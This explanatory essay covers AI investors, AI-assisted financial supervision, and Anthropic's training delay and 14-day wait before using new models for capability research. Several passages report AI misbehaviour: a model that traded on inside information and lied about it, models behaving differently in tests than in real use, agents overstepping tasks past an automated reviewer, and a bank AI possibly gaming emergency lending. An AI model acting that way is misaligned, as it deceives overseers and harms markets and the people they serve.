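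Simulations suggest that the behavior of AI investors depends on the kind of AI. When economists had artificial investors decide whether to withdraw their money, programs that learned by trial and error generally coordinated well, but withdrew too much when there was a risk of default. Investors built on language models reasoned correctly about the situation but held differing beliefs, so they coordinated less and were harder to predict. This is some evidence against the fear that all language models will act alike, but it is not very reassuring, because supervisors also need to know roughly how investors will behave in a crisis.

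The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are running a joint test called *Project Logos* (2026). It puts portfolio managers built on language models into a simulated market and compares them with managers that follow fixed rules. Researchers will observe how each kind interprets information, divides its money between investments and responds to constraints. According to a project poster, they will also study what makes the agents act alike, whether stress amplifies this, and which interventions change it. The BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026 and has published no results.

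The comparison with fixed rules is well chosen because rule-based programs can herd too, and regulators need to know whether language models make herding worse. Even a clear result will soon be out of date, since a new version of a model may behave differently, but regulators could repeat the simulation for each widely used model. Breeden also cited evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real situations. Addressing that problem would require records from real trading.

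### AI in the hands of supervisors

Supervisors today rely on periodic reports and inspections. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that supervisors can't keep up with AI in private firms unless they use it themselves, and propose linking a supervisor's AI directly to the banks'. The supervisor could then test how every bank's system would respond if the bank lost, say, a tenth of its deposits within an hour. If eight out of ten systems would sell the same bonds, the supervisor would have found a danger that no bank could see in its own accounts.

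Another proposal is emergency lending that starts automatically. A central bank might agree in advance to lend against pledged collateral whenever a bank's withdrawals exceed a set amount in an hour. Silicon Valley Bank, which spent its last night trying to pledge collateral by hand, shows why this could help. But an automatic facility would lend to sound and failing banks alike, and a bank's AI might learn to trigger it to get cheap loans. The central bank would have to value the collateral cautiously beforehand and charge enough to discourage this.

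The article that proposes the plan also contains the strongest evidence against it. If banks' systems make the same mistakes because they come from the same suppliers, a supervisor that buys from those suppliers will make them too. Resilient Cyber reports Anthropic's figures for an automated reviewer that decides whether Claude Code's actions may go ahead. The reviewer wrongly blocks only 0.4% of ordinary actions but misses 17% of those in which the agent oversteps its task. Two such reviewers would together miss about 3% if their weaknesses were unrelated, but if their weaknesses were identical, they would still miss 17% and the second would only make people more confident in the result.

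Danielsson and Uthemann would prefer supervisors to have their own AI systems or develop them with domestic firms. They doubt that most authorities can afford their own, since a good private system costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Authorities in several countries could share the cost by training one system together. Each would train it on its own confidential data and pass on only the resulting model settings. This would give them a better system, but they would all have the same blind spots.

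A bank's AI may also mislead the supervisor's AI. The article cites a 2024 experiment in which Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn told a language model to comply with securities law. The model traded on inside information anyway and lied about it. A supervisor should therefore compare the answers a bank's system gives in an exercise with its later actions in the market.

Responsibility is already hard to assign when a bank's AI causes damage, because the bank, its supplier, its executives and the model's developer can each blame the others. An AI supervisor adds another party. A bank could argue that the supervisor's system had tested its strategy and found no problem, and a bank whose trading was wrongly suspended would want to know which official had decided it. Breeden's proposals mostly avoid this problem because she would use AI to gather information, generate scenarios and perhaps simulate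 the whole financial system, while officials would still make the decisions. Officials could also let software carry out a rule they had written and signed. Keeping officials in charge causes delay, however, and SVB's supervisors were slow even when they had the facts.

### Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait

AI developers can also set rules for themselves. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's protection against theft and its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend.

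Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps to build a better one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) mentions a METR finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

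Only the 14-day wait is a pre-commitment rule, since it takes effect whenever Anthropic finishes such a model. The training delay was a single decision, and managers will have to decide in January whether to extend it. Unlike most controls that regulators use, both slow the fast actor down instead of helping the overseer speed up.

Forecasters have estimated the effects with a model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) provides the figures for the delay and for automation. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) provides those for superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people.

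| Measure | What it postpones | By how much | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all office work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
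| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all office work | 3½–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The six-week delay has little effect because Anthropic's other research continues. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to each successive model. But researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse, so each wait delays progress by less than 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) imagines six more generations of models after self-improvement takes off. Six waits would delay progress by 84 days even if all research stopped during each one.

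These estimates are medians from very wide ranges. They all come from the same forecasting model, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate. Lifland thinks the figure for the six-week delay is slightly too low. The estimates for the wait assume that the developer keeps to it throughout, and Lifland's 60–90-day figures also assume that the wait covers every small improvement from January 2027.

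Amodei has argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. By these estimates, neither measure would provide nearly that much time. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times attributes the shorter period to commercial pressure. Häggström calls the offer inadequate, and it is clearly inadequate as a way of postponing dangerous AI.

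A delay can still help if people use the time. Amodei says the training delay helped Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. A 14-day wait gives outside evaluators a chance to test a model before it helps to design its successor. But when Anthropic investigated why its models had attacked real companies, rerunning three incidents took more than a month, so a similar fault could easily remain unexplained when the wait ends. The promise to wait also leaves Anthropic free to use the new model for other internal work from the first day.

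### Who can enforce a developer's promise

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls these steps by Anthropic voluntary and unilateral, and hopes to formalise them over time. Until then, Anthropic can drop them. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, the company previously delayed the release of its Mythos model for four months. That makes the new promises more credible, but Anthropic itself decided when to end the delay.

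Outsiders would first have to find out whether the company was keeping its word. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asks whether Anthropic might simply have reached a natural gap between training runs. The METR staff inside the company could perhaps answer that, and they may publish what they find. Anthropic's own reports are weaker evidence because, as Amodei wrote in September, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

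California's SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework, so Anthropic could make the wait binding by writing it into its framework. But the fines are small for a company that large, and Anthropic could amend the framework as long as it published its reasons.

Competition also limits what a company will promise. Amodei notes that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company can recover from a 14-day delay, but it might lose the lead if it waited 90 days and its rivals did not. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies describe this pressure against slowing down alone. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow everyone down. Lifland also thinks a domestic slowdown would be too short without an agreement with China.

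Amodei wants a law that imposes the waiting period on all frontier developers, with an agency able to lengthen it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes how such a waiting period might work. The developer computes a hash of the new model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model, and files it with an auditor. The waiting period starts then, and until it ends the developer may use that version only for safety tests. A developer that wrongly treats a model as exempt pays a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor can release one named version early, for instance to counter a model that is already causing damage.

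The hash proves that a particular version existed on a particular date, but not that the company left it alone for the next 14 or 90 days. During the wait, the auditor would have to check that by reading the records of what ran on the developer's computers. If the auditor found a breach only months later, the new model could already have helped to build its successor. The agency would therefore need the power to stop such work at once. Lifland supports giving the government that power, though he expects disputes over how to judge the risks. A fine could discourage the next breach, but it could not remove what the first breach had contributed to the new model.
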